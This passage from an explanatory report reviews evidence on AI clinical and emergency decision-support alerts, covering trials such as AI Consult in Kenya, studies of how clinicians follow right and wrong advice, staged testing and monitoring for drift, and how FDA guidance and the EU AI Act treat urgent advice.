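| Last colour | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors | Test errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
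| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

Worse colours went with more errors in diagnosis and treatment, but the colours carried no information about errors in tests. The physicians found an error in a third of the treatments that had a green tick, so a clinician who took the tick as approval would have been too trusting. The physicians' standard was strict, though, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error.

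The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. Since it took about 14 visits to avoid one treatment error, each avoided error took roughly 48 extra minutes of clinician time. The system also responded about 7.5 times per visit. Most responses did not interrupt anyone, but a red pop-up appeared on more than a third of visits, which is a lot for a system meant to interrupt only for serious problems. Some clinicians complained of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alerts because they get too many.

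Penda's safety reports from the study include one death in each group. In the group without AI, a young adult with chest pain died after the system generated several red alerts that clinicians in that group could not see. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died after the system generated red alerts recommending oxygen. This was early in the first month, when the pop-ups did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts.

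### A randomised trial with too few treatment failures

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI Consult helped patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or specialist care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each case came from.

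Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so there may have been no effect.

The raw rates and the adjusted result point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison:

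| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) | 14 of 400 (3.5%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,400 (2.2%) | 24 of 1,400 (1.7%) |

Patients do better with AI in each clinic but worse overall, because most patients in the AI group come from the clinic where more treatments fail. The figure adjusted for clinic is therefore the better guide, but it is weak evidence of benefit because it depends so much on the adjustment.

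The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller effect. The estimated effect was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* quotes one of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, as saying that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

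The records improved again. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. But clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly about as often in both groups, and those with AI Consult did not diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition more often. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, so the large time increase in the earlier study did not recur. The model cost 4 US cents per patient.

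Two features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Penda added no new incentives to use the system, and in the earlier study the alerts had little effect before the coaching began. The trial also started four days after that study ended, in the same network and with a new random assignment. Some clinicians in the group without AI Consult had probably just spent weeks using it and may have kept what they had learned.

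### What the review of 1,000 red alerts shows

Agweyu and colleagues also had the expert panel review 1,000 red alerts from the trial, what the clinician did after each one, and whether that response was justified:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 49.4%, mostly 42.4%, neutral 4.0%, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 3.1%, unsafe and inappropriate 1.1% |
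| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not at all 23.2% |
| Was the clinician's response justified? | Yes 28.4%, no 71.6% |

The panel disapproved of 716 responses, but clinicians rejected only 232 alerts outright, so in at least 484 of the disapproved responses the clinician had followed some or all of the advice. The main problem, in the panel's view, was therefore that clinicians did part of what the alert recommended and left out the rest.

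Override rates, the share of alerts that people dismiss, are hard to compare because they depend on what counts as an override. The rate here was 23% if an override means ignoring an alert completely, but 80.5% if it means anything short of following the advice in full.

Advice can be safe and appropriate without being needed. The panel's 92% doesn't measure how often the clinician had made a serious mistake, so it is not a positive predictive value. In the 2025 study, only 46% of the diagnoses that stayed red contained an error. A clinical officer told NPR that the recommendations were seldom wrong but helped her only about half the time. She also described a yellow alert that led her to listen to a baby's heart and find signs of a defect she would otherwise have missed.

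The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly. It had no patients waiting, and clinicians sometimes know things that the record doesn't convey. One clinician in the earlier study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. But clinicians in a hurry may also have clicked past sound advice. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

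The panel compared the advice with its own judgement, not with patients' outcomes, so its ratings don't show that patients would have done better if clinicians had followed every alert. It also looked only at red alerts, so the review can't show how often the system stayed green or yellow when something was seriously wrong. About 1 in 24 red alerts gave advice that was at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so always following them would do some harm.

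In the review, clinicians fully followed at most 195 of the 918 safe recommendations, or 21%. This is a maximum because it assumes that every recommendation they fully followed was safe. It is close to the 23% of wrong answers that clinicians corrected in the trauma-room experiment.

### Alerts that summon a rapid response team

Some hospitals send alerts to a rapid response team, a group of critical care staff whose job is to go to a ward when a patient there gets worse. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, describes a study of 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 of its hospitals. Software called the Epic Deterioration Index recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. When a patient reached the highest risk category, the system notified the team automatically.

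The group had tested the alerts at one hospital first. According to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* in Becker's Hospital Review, staff looked at how often the alerts fired and for whom, made them less sensitive, and set the red level at a score of 60 or more. They decided to alert the rapid response team instead of the patient's doctor or nurse.

After the change, the share of high-risk stays in which the team came rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were.

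The study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements in care may have contributed to the fall in mortality. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, therefore describes the result as an association. If the additional team visits had caused the whole fall, every 27 visits would have prevented about 10 deaths, which is hard to believe. The researchers credit staff training and greater awareness as well as the alerts.

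An earlier study of the same index used a stronger method. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covers 9,938 patients at one hospital, where an alert started a joint procedure for nurses and doctors. It compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be almost equally ill. The alerts reduced emergencies, defined as rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests, by 10.4 percentage points. This study therefore treats a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas in New Jersey more of these calls were a sign of success, so a designer has to decide in advance whether an alert should lead to more calls or fewer.

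The best evidence that such warnings save lives comes from a randomised trial, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. The system analysed notes as nurses wrote them. In units with the warnings, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

Hospitals also limit how many alerts reach the team. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes a programme in which nurses working remotely reviewed the records of patients flagged by the software before anyone contacted the team. This raises the share of alerts that are right but adds some delay. Duke University's health innovation institute, DIHI, describes a system that pages staff about a patient and then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours. The pause prevents repeated alarms,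 but staff need to know about it.

### Kidney alerts that changed nothing

Chronic kidney disease often has no early symptoms, so doctors have to test blood and urine to find it. A trial in 65 primary care centres in Stockholm added kidney alerts to an existing alert system. The new alerts flagged patients missing a test or a recommended medicine and suggested ordering it. Créon, one of the researchers, reports in *CKD Alerts Did Not Improve Primary Care Screening* (2026) that 62% of eligible patients in centres with the alerts had the blood test within a year, compared with 65% in the other centres, and 42% had the urine test, compared with 44%. Neither difference was significant, and the alerts did not clearly improve repeat testing, treatment or referral either.

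A missing kidney test can wait until the next visit, unlike care for a patient who is deteriorating on a ward. *CKD Alert Design May Limit Clinician Action* (Créon, 2026) suggests that doctors may have had too many messages, and that the alerts competed with the patient's reason for visiting. The patient also had to turn up for the test, and someone had to read the result. Blood testing rates ranged from about 27% to 84% between centres, so local routines seem to have mattered far more than the alerts. The team is still analysing how doctors used the system.

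Zheng, Hui and Yang (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care*, tested another kidney disease system with 3,390 patients in 30 centres in China. HealthDay's *Clinical Decision Support System Does Not Improve CKD Outcomes* (2026) reports that after six months the system had improved neither doctors' behaviour nor patients' health. Kidney specialists trained the staff in both groups, so the result shows only that the software added nothing to the training.

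Two other kidney projects had more success. An American trial sent primary care doctors an alert about patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* explains that the alert came with orders already ticked for a medicine, a blood test and a specialist's opinion. According to HCPLive, blood pressure fell significantly more with the alert than with usual care, but about the same share of patients in both groups had it under control. Halpern (2026), in *How Lab-Based Risk Flags Help Overcome Clinical Inertia in CKD*, describes a Canadian researcher's project that flagged about 3 in 10 patients as high risk and also sent doctors quarterly reports on their own performance. Doctors then prescribed more of the recommended treatments. As with Penda's coaching, the effect of the feedback is hard to separate from that of the flags.

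### Emergency doctors and dispatchers

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) reports on SHAKED, a language-model assistant for doctors in a hospital emergency department. The study included 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool for four weeks while the other did not. According to Yesil's summary in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026), experts judged 99 of 100 sampled responses appropriate, but patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units.

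Doctors had to open SHAKED themselves, as with the first version of AI Consult. Their use of it fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds of use fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance four hours later. Yesil blames fatigue, though some of the decline over the four weeks may have been the novelty wearing off. Doctors were more likely to use it when consulting radiologists, which suggests they saved it for cases where they expected it to help.

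The Copenhagen dispatchers didn't have to open anything, but their warning didn't significantly improve recognition either. One possible reason is that it came without an explanation, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. AI Consult gives a reason and a suggested action with each alert, which the clinician can compare with the record. The dispatchers could only question the caller further. But an explanation would have taken time to read.

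### Which alerts led to action

| System | Who had to act | Randomised? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, 2025 | Clinician writing the record | Yes | Fewer errors in the records |
| AI Consult, trial | Clinician writing the record | Yes | Better records, no clear effect on patients |
| New Jersey warnings | Rapid response team | No | More team visits, fewer deaths |
| Warnings from nurses' notes | Hospital staff | Yes | Fewer deaths |
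| Stockholm kidney alerts | Primary care staff | Yes | No improvement |
| Chinese kidney system | Primary care doctor | Yes | No improvement beyond training |
| American blood pressure alert | Primary care doctor | Yes | Lower blood pressure |
| SHAKED | Emergency doctor who chose to open it | No | Same length of stay |
| Copenhagen warnings | Dispatcher | Yes | No significant improvement |

Accurate advice was not enough to make alerts succeed. Experts approved of nearly all of SHAKED's responses, and the Stockholm alerts pointed to real gaps in care. The more successful alerts tended to reach someone who could act at once and make the next step obvious or easy. A rapid response team has no other patient in the room when it gets a call, and a doctor shown a pre-selected order only has to sign it. Follow-up also seems to help, since Penda's clinicians resolved many more red alerts once someone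 was measuring whether they did.

Differences in how researchers measured success may explain part of the pattern. The New Jersey study found a large fall in deaths but was not randomised, while the strictest tests of the kidney alerts and the dispatcher warnings found no clear benefit. The trials also measured different outcomes, and it is easier to improve a written record than to prevent a treatment failure that happens to only 2% of patients. None of these studies sent the same alert to different people or compared a pre-ticked order with an unticked one, so the reasons some alerts worked remain plausible guesses.

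## Testing the person and the system together, before and after release

Before installing an advisory system, a designer usually knows how often its model is right. That figure does not predict how often the people who use the system will be right, because it leaves out what they do with good and bad advice. If A is the share of cases with correct advice, then:

accuracy with advice = A × (share of decisions right after correct advice) + (1 − A) × (share right after wrong advice)

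Testing models without their users can favor the system that leads to worse decisions, as two hypothetical systems show. The first is right 90% of the time, and people almost always follow it. They decide correctly in 95% of cases when its advice is correct but only 10% when it is wrong, so they are right 86.5% of the time overall. The second is right only 85% of the time, but it shows its evidence in a way that lets people catch half its errors. If they again decide correctly in 95% of cases when the advice is correct, they are right 88.3% of the time overall.

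People working with an AI can do better than the AI alone on one task and worse on another, even when the AI is equally accurate on both. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they did worse than the AI by itself. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think the likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgement.

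### Averages over hundreds of experiments

That example comes from a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first. This time, AI agents found the papers and extracted the results.

Both analyses measure differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. At a g of 0.5, the average person in one group does better than about 69% of the other group. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

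| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---:|---:|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

AI usually improved people's results, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. For an advisory system, the comparison with people alone (first row) is often more relevant, because a hospital or airline may not be allowed to leave the decision to software. The second row gives some idea of how much good advice people fail to use.

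In the 2024 analysis, the loss came from experiments in which the AI alone outperformed people alone (g = −0.54). When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). Over 95% of the systems left the final decision to the person, as an advisory system does.

The first analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the second found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations. Neither finding settles whether explanations help, because each comes from comparing different experiments, which also differ in their tasks and participants. The second row for 2026 uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work. Neither analysis gives separate results for tasks with a deadline. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor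 for any one clinic or control room.

### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

An average can also hide what happens when the advice is wrong. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment at Ohio State University with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a ten-point scale. Good performance meant high ratings for patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings for the others.

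Participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results in every case. In some cases they had no AI, and in others they also saw a predicted chance of an emergency, notes marking the relevant data, or both. The algorithm's performance on the cases ranged from good to badly wrong.

With the most accurate predictions, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI, and with the most misleading ones they did 96% to 120% worse. A fall of more than 100% presumably means that they rated stable patients as more concerning than emergencies. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy, so the two should have complemented each other, but the wrong predictions led nurses to misjudge those cases.

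The notes did little to prevent this. Rayo said in *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the notes had.

Suppose good predictions improve nurses' performance by 60% and misleading ones reduce it by 108%, both relative to the same baseline. If one case in five has a misleading prediction, average performance still rises by about 26%. A hospital that looked only at the average would approve the system, even though nurses would perform much worse with it on a fifth of their patients.

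Most participants were students, and the largest losses came from the most misleading predictions, which may be rare in practice. The experiment shows how badly people can do with wrong advice, but a hospital would need its own data to find out how often that happens.

### Four stages of testing

In a **silent trial**, the system runs on real cases and logs the advice it would have given, without showing it to users. This measures its hit and false-alarm rates on local cases, how many alerts it would raise in the busiest hour, how fast it responds and how often it fails. Because users don't see the advice, the trial can't measure how they would react to it.

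The length of the trial depends on how many problems it has to include. If the problem occurs in 1% of cases, 10,000 cases contain about 100 problems. If the system catches 85 of them, its true hit rate is probably between 77% and 91%. Cardiac arrests make up 0.7% of calls in Copenhagen, so the same precision there would take over 14,000 calls. Someone also has to look for problems among the cases the system did not flag, because the log alone will show false alarms but not misses. The trial needs a rule for what to do when the hidden log shows someone in immediate danger.

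In a simulation, intended users work through realistic cases at the speed of the actual job, and the designer includes some wrong advice. This is the safest stage to measure how often people follow wrong advice, because no patient or passenger can be harmed. Morey and colleagues recommend looking separately at cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails. The simulation should also include cases where the system misses a problem, goes down or defers.

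Planted errors should be rare, since people who meet one every few minutes will become more suspicious than they would be at work. Recruiting more people is better than planting more errors. If 25 people each see four planted errors, they have 100 chances in total to follow wrong advice. If they follow it 30 times, the true rate is probably between 22% and 40%, though the range should be somewhat wider because one person's answers tend to be alike. That is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness but not to choose between two similar displays. Distinguishing a 30% rate from a 20% rate would take about 300 chances with each display.

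Hospitals can learn a lot from simulations before they buy a system. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* describes hospitals writing their own clinical scenarios and running test deployments before signing. But a simulation can't show how people behave after months of routine use, or when they are tired and know that a mistake has consequences.

In a staged release, the system first goes live in one ward or on one shift, with someone watching closely. This exposes problems with the surrounding work, such as alerts that reach the wrong person or arrive after the decision. It doesn't show reliably whether the system helps, because the first ward often has the keenest staff and other things change at the same time. But if the organisation randomises the order in which wards get the system, it can compare wards that have it with those still waiting.

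Early use without incidents does little to rule out rare harms. If no serious incident occurs in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1 in 100 after 300 alerts.

**A randomised comparison.** Only this stage gives a reliable estimate of the system's effect on outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly:

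cases per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / difference²

Here p is the average of the two success rates. In the Copenhagen trial, the success rate rose from 90.5% to 93.1%. For a gain of that size, the formula gives about 1,800 cardiac arrests per group. The group that saw the warnings had 318, so the trial could easily have missed a real improvement this large. Rare outcomes require even larger trials, which is why the Kenyan trial would have needed about 139,000 people.

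The designer also has to decide what to randomise. Showing or hiding each alert at random, as in Copenhagen, needs the fewest cases but can't reveal how people behave during silences. Randomising people or wards can, but it takes more cases because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01 between their results, the number of cases needed nearly doubles.

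Many systems are never tested in live use with the people who rely on them. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviewed 13 reports on AI agents in nursing, and only two had evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | When the person's first answer was wrong and the advice right, how often they switched to it |
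| Correct advice rejected | How often they kept a wrong answer in those same cases |
| Wrong advice followed | How often the final decision matched wrong advice |
| Response time | Time from the advice appearing to the person's action, including the slowest tenth |
| Alerts per hour | Alerts each person receives, in the busiest hour as well as on average |
| Errors during silence | Problems that people missed when the system showed nothing, compared with people who have no system |
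| Performance with the system off | Accuracy and speed on similar cases without the system, before release and at intervals afterwards |

A designer who measures only how often people follow wrong advice could reward a display that makes them ignore all advice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an art-judgement experiment with 244 people and found that those who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

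Liu also shows why a test should record people's first answers. In a dermatology study, 223 participants, who averaged more than 15 years of experience in the field, were right 51.0% of the time before receiving wrong advice and 43.9% afterward. The cases were hard, and the wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Without the first answers, the advice would seem to have done more harm than it did. In the art experiment, accuracy fell much further, from 51.2% to 34.0%.

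Asking people for their own answer before they see the system's advice takes time, so a designer may want to do it in the simulation and drop it from the live system. After release, the designer can instead compare people who use the system with people who work without it.

Questionnaires about trust can't replace these measures, because someone may trust a system without assessing its advice, or distrust it and have to follow it anyway (Raees and Papangelis, 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*). Their review covers 22 studies that measured how people used right and wrong advice, 20 of which tested novices. Better self-knowledge doesn't guarantee better decisions. In a logical-reasoning experiment that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial helped people judge their own performance more accurately, but they did no better when the AI was wrong.

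Regularly testing people with the system off shows how well they would cope in an outage and whether they are losing skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether information was true or false, with and without help from a chatbot. They were more accurate with it, but over four weeks their accuracy on items they judged alone afterwards fell. The task was neither urgent nor professional work, so the loss could be smaller or larger among trained staff.

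### How people miss a slow decline

A system that passed every test can get worse later because its cases change, a sensor drifts or the supplier updates the model. Staff may not notice. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people checked an automated aid that looked for scratches on phone screens. After learning how reliable the aid was, they checked 100 more of its judgements and pressed a button if they thought it had got worse. In some rounds, its reliability had fallen by 5 or 10 percentage points.

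These are the chances that a typical participant had reported a decline, calculated from the fitted model for an aid that started at 90% reliability:

| True fall in reliability | After 20 checks | After 40 checks | After 100 checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5 points | 3% | 13% | 55% |
| 10 points | 14% | 53% | 94% |

When the aid's accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, its error rate doubled, yet after 40 checks only about half the participants would have reported the decline. When accuracy started at 75%, participants reported small declines sooner, but by the end 31% would have reported a decline when nothing had changed.

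People often missed the five-point fall because 100 cases gave them too little evidence, not because they were careless. A statistician who counted the errors in those cases and accepted the same 9% risk of a false report would also have caught it less than 60% of the time. People usually have even less evidence at work, where, unlike in the experiment, they may not be looking for a decline or checking every judgement.

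Even an obvious drop in the quality of an AI's advice harms people's decisions before they adapt. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, the AI's advice went from 80% good to 20% good after 20 trials. Players had chosen good moves 70% of the time before the change, but did so only 21% of the time in the next five trials and 33% in the five after that. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse.

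In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people followed an unhelpful language model less when they learned the correct answers. Without this feedback, the models changed people's minds 89% of the time when people had little confidence in their first answer. With feedback, an unhelpful model still did so 61% of the time. Telling staff how cases turned out is therefore useful, but it can't be the only safeguard.

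The organisation can do better by pooling cases from all its staff. Suppose it checks 400 randomly chosen cases a month and expects 10% of the advice to be wrong, which is 40 errors. It could investigate whenever it finds more than 52. If the error rate stayed at 10%, this would happen in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 15%, it would happen in about 85% of months. The sample should include cases where the system was silent, so that the organisation can tell if the system is more often failing to speak when it should.

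Confirming the correct answers can take weeks, so the organisation should also monitor figures that are available immediately. A sudden change in alerts per hour, response times or the share of cases with missing data is a reason to investigate, even though it doesn't show what went wrong. Someone needs the authority to raise the alert threshold or switch the system off, under rules agreed before release.

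Morey and colleagues warn that fixing each fault as it appears is not enough, since a fix can introduce new faults and no test finds every fault. A sensible response is to repeat the simulation after each major update, and to train staff to recognise and recover from wrong advice.

### What regulators ask of urgent advice

Aircraft alerts have to meet certification rules before they are used in flight. The rules for clinical software in the United States depend largely on whether the law counts it as a medical device. The law excludes decision-support software for health professionals if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

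Urgent advice fails this test, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), because a professional who has to make a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time for such a review. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from ordinary medical data, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. An explanation alone therefore can't exempt urgent advice from the device rules.

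The current version of the FDA's guidance, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued earlier that month. Law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers urgency under both the third and fourth criteria and has moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth. The third criterion requires that software support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria.

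The FDA states that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Cooley calls this controversial and notes that the only support the FDA cites is a 2004 paper. Later experiments partly support the claim, since deadlines increased overreliance mainly when people saw the advice before answering. The more basic argument, that people can't review what they have no time to read, doesn't depend on this evidence.

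For software that developers want to keep outside the device rules, the guidance recommends describing the data and validation in plain language and showing when a patient's information is missing. It adds that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether professionals can review the advice in practice. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't set out the tests a device must pass.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article sets no minimum time for reviewing advice and no limit on how much wrong advice people may follow. Morey and colleagues criticise it for requiring oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's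 decisions.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes software that classifies emergency calls, so it would probably cover a system like Copenhagen's. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices among the Annex I products.

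The amendment also narrows which product components count as high-risk. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it provides only "user assistance" or convenience. A warning system would normally have a safety function. It is less clear whether a general assistant that sometimes mentions a danger has one, because this depends on the purpose its provider declares.
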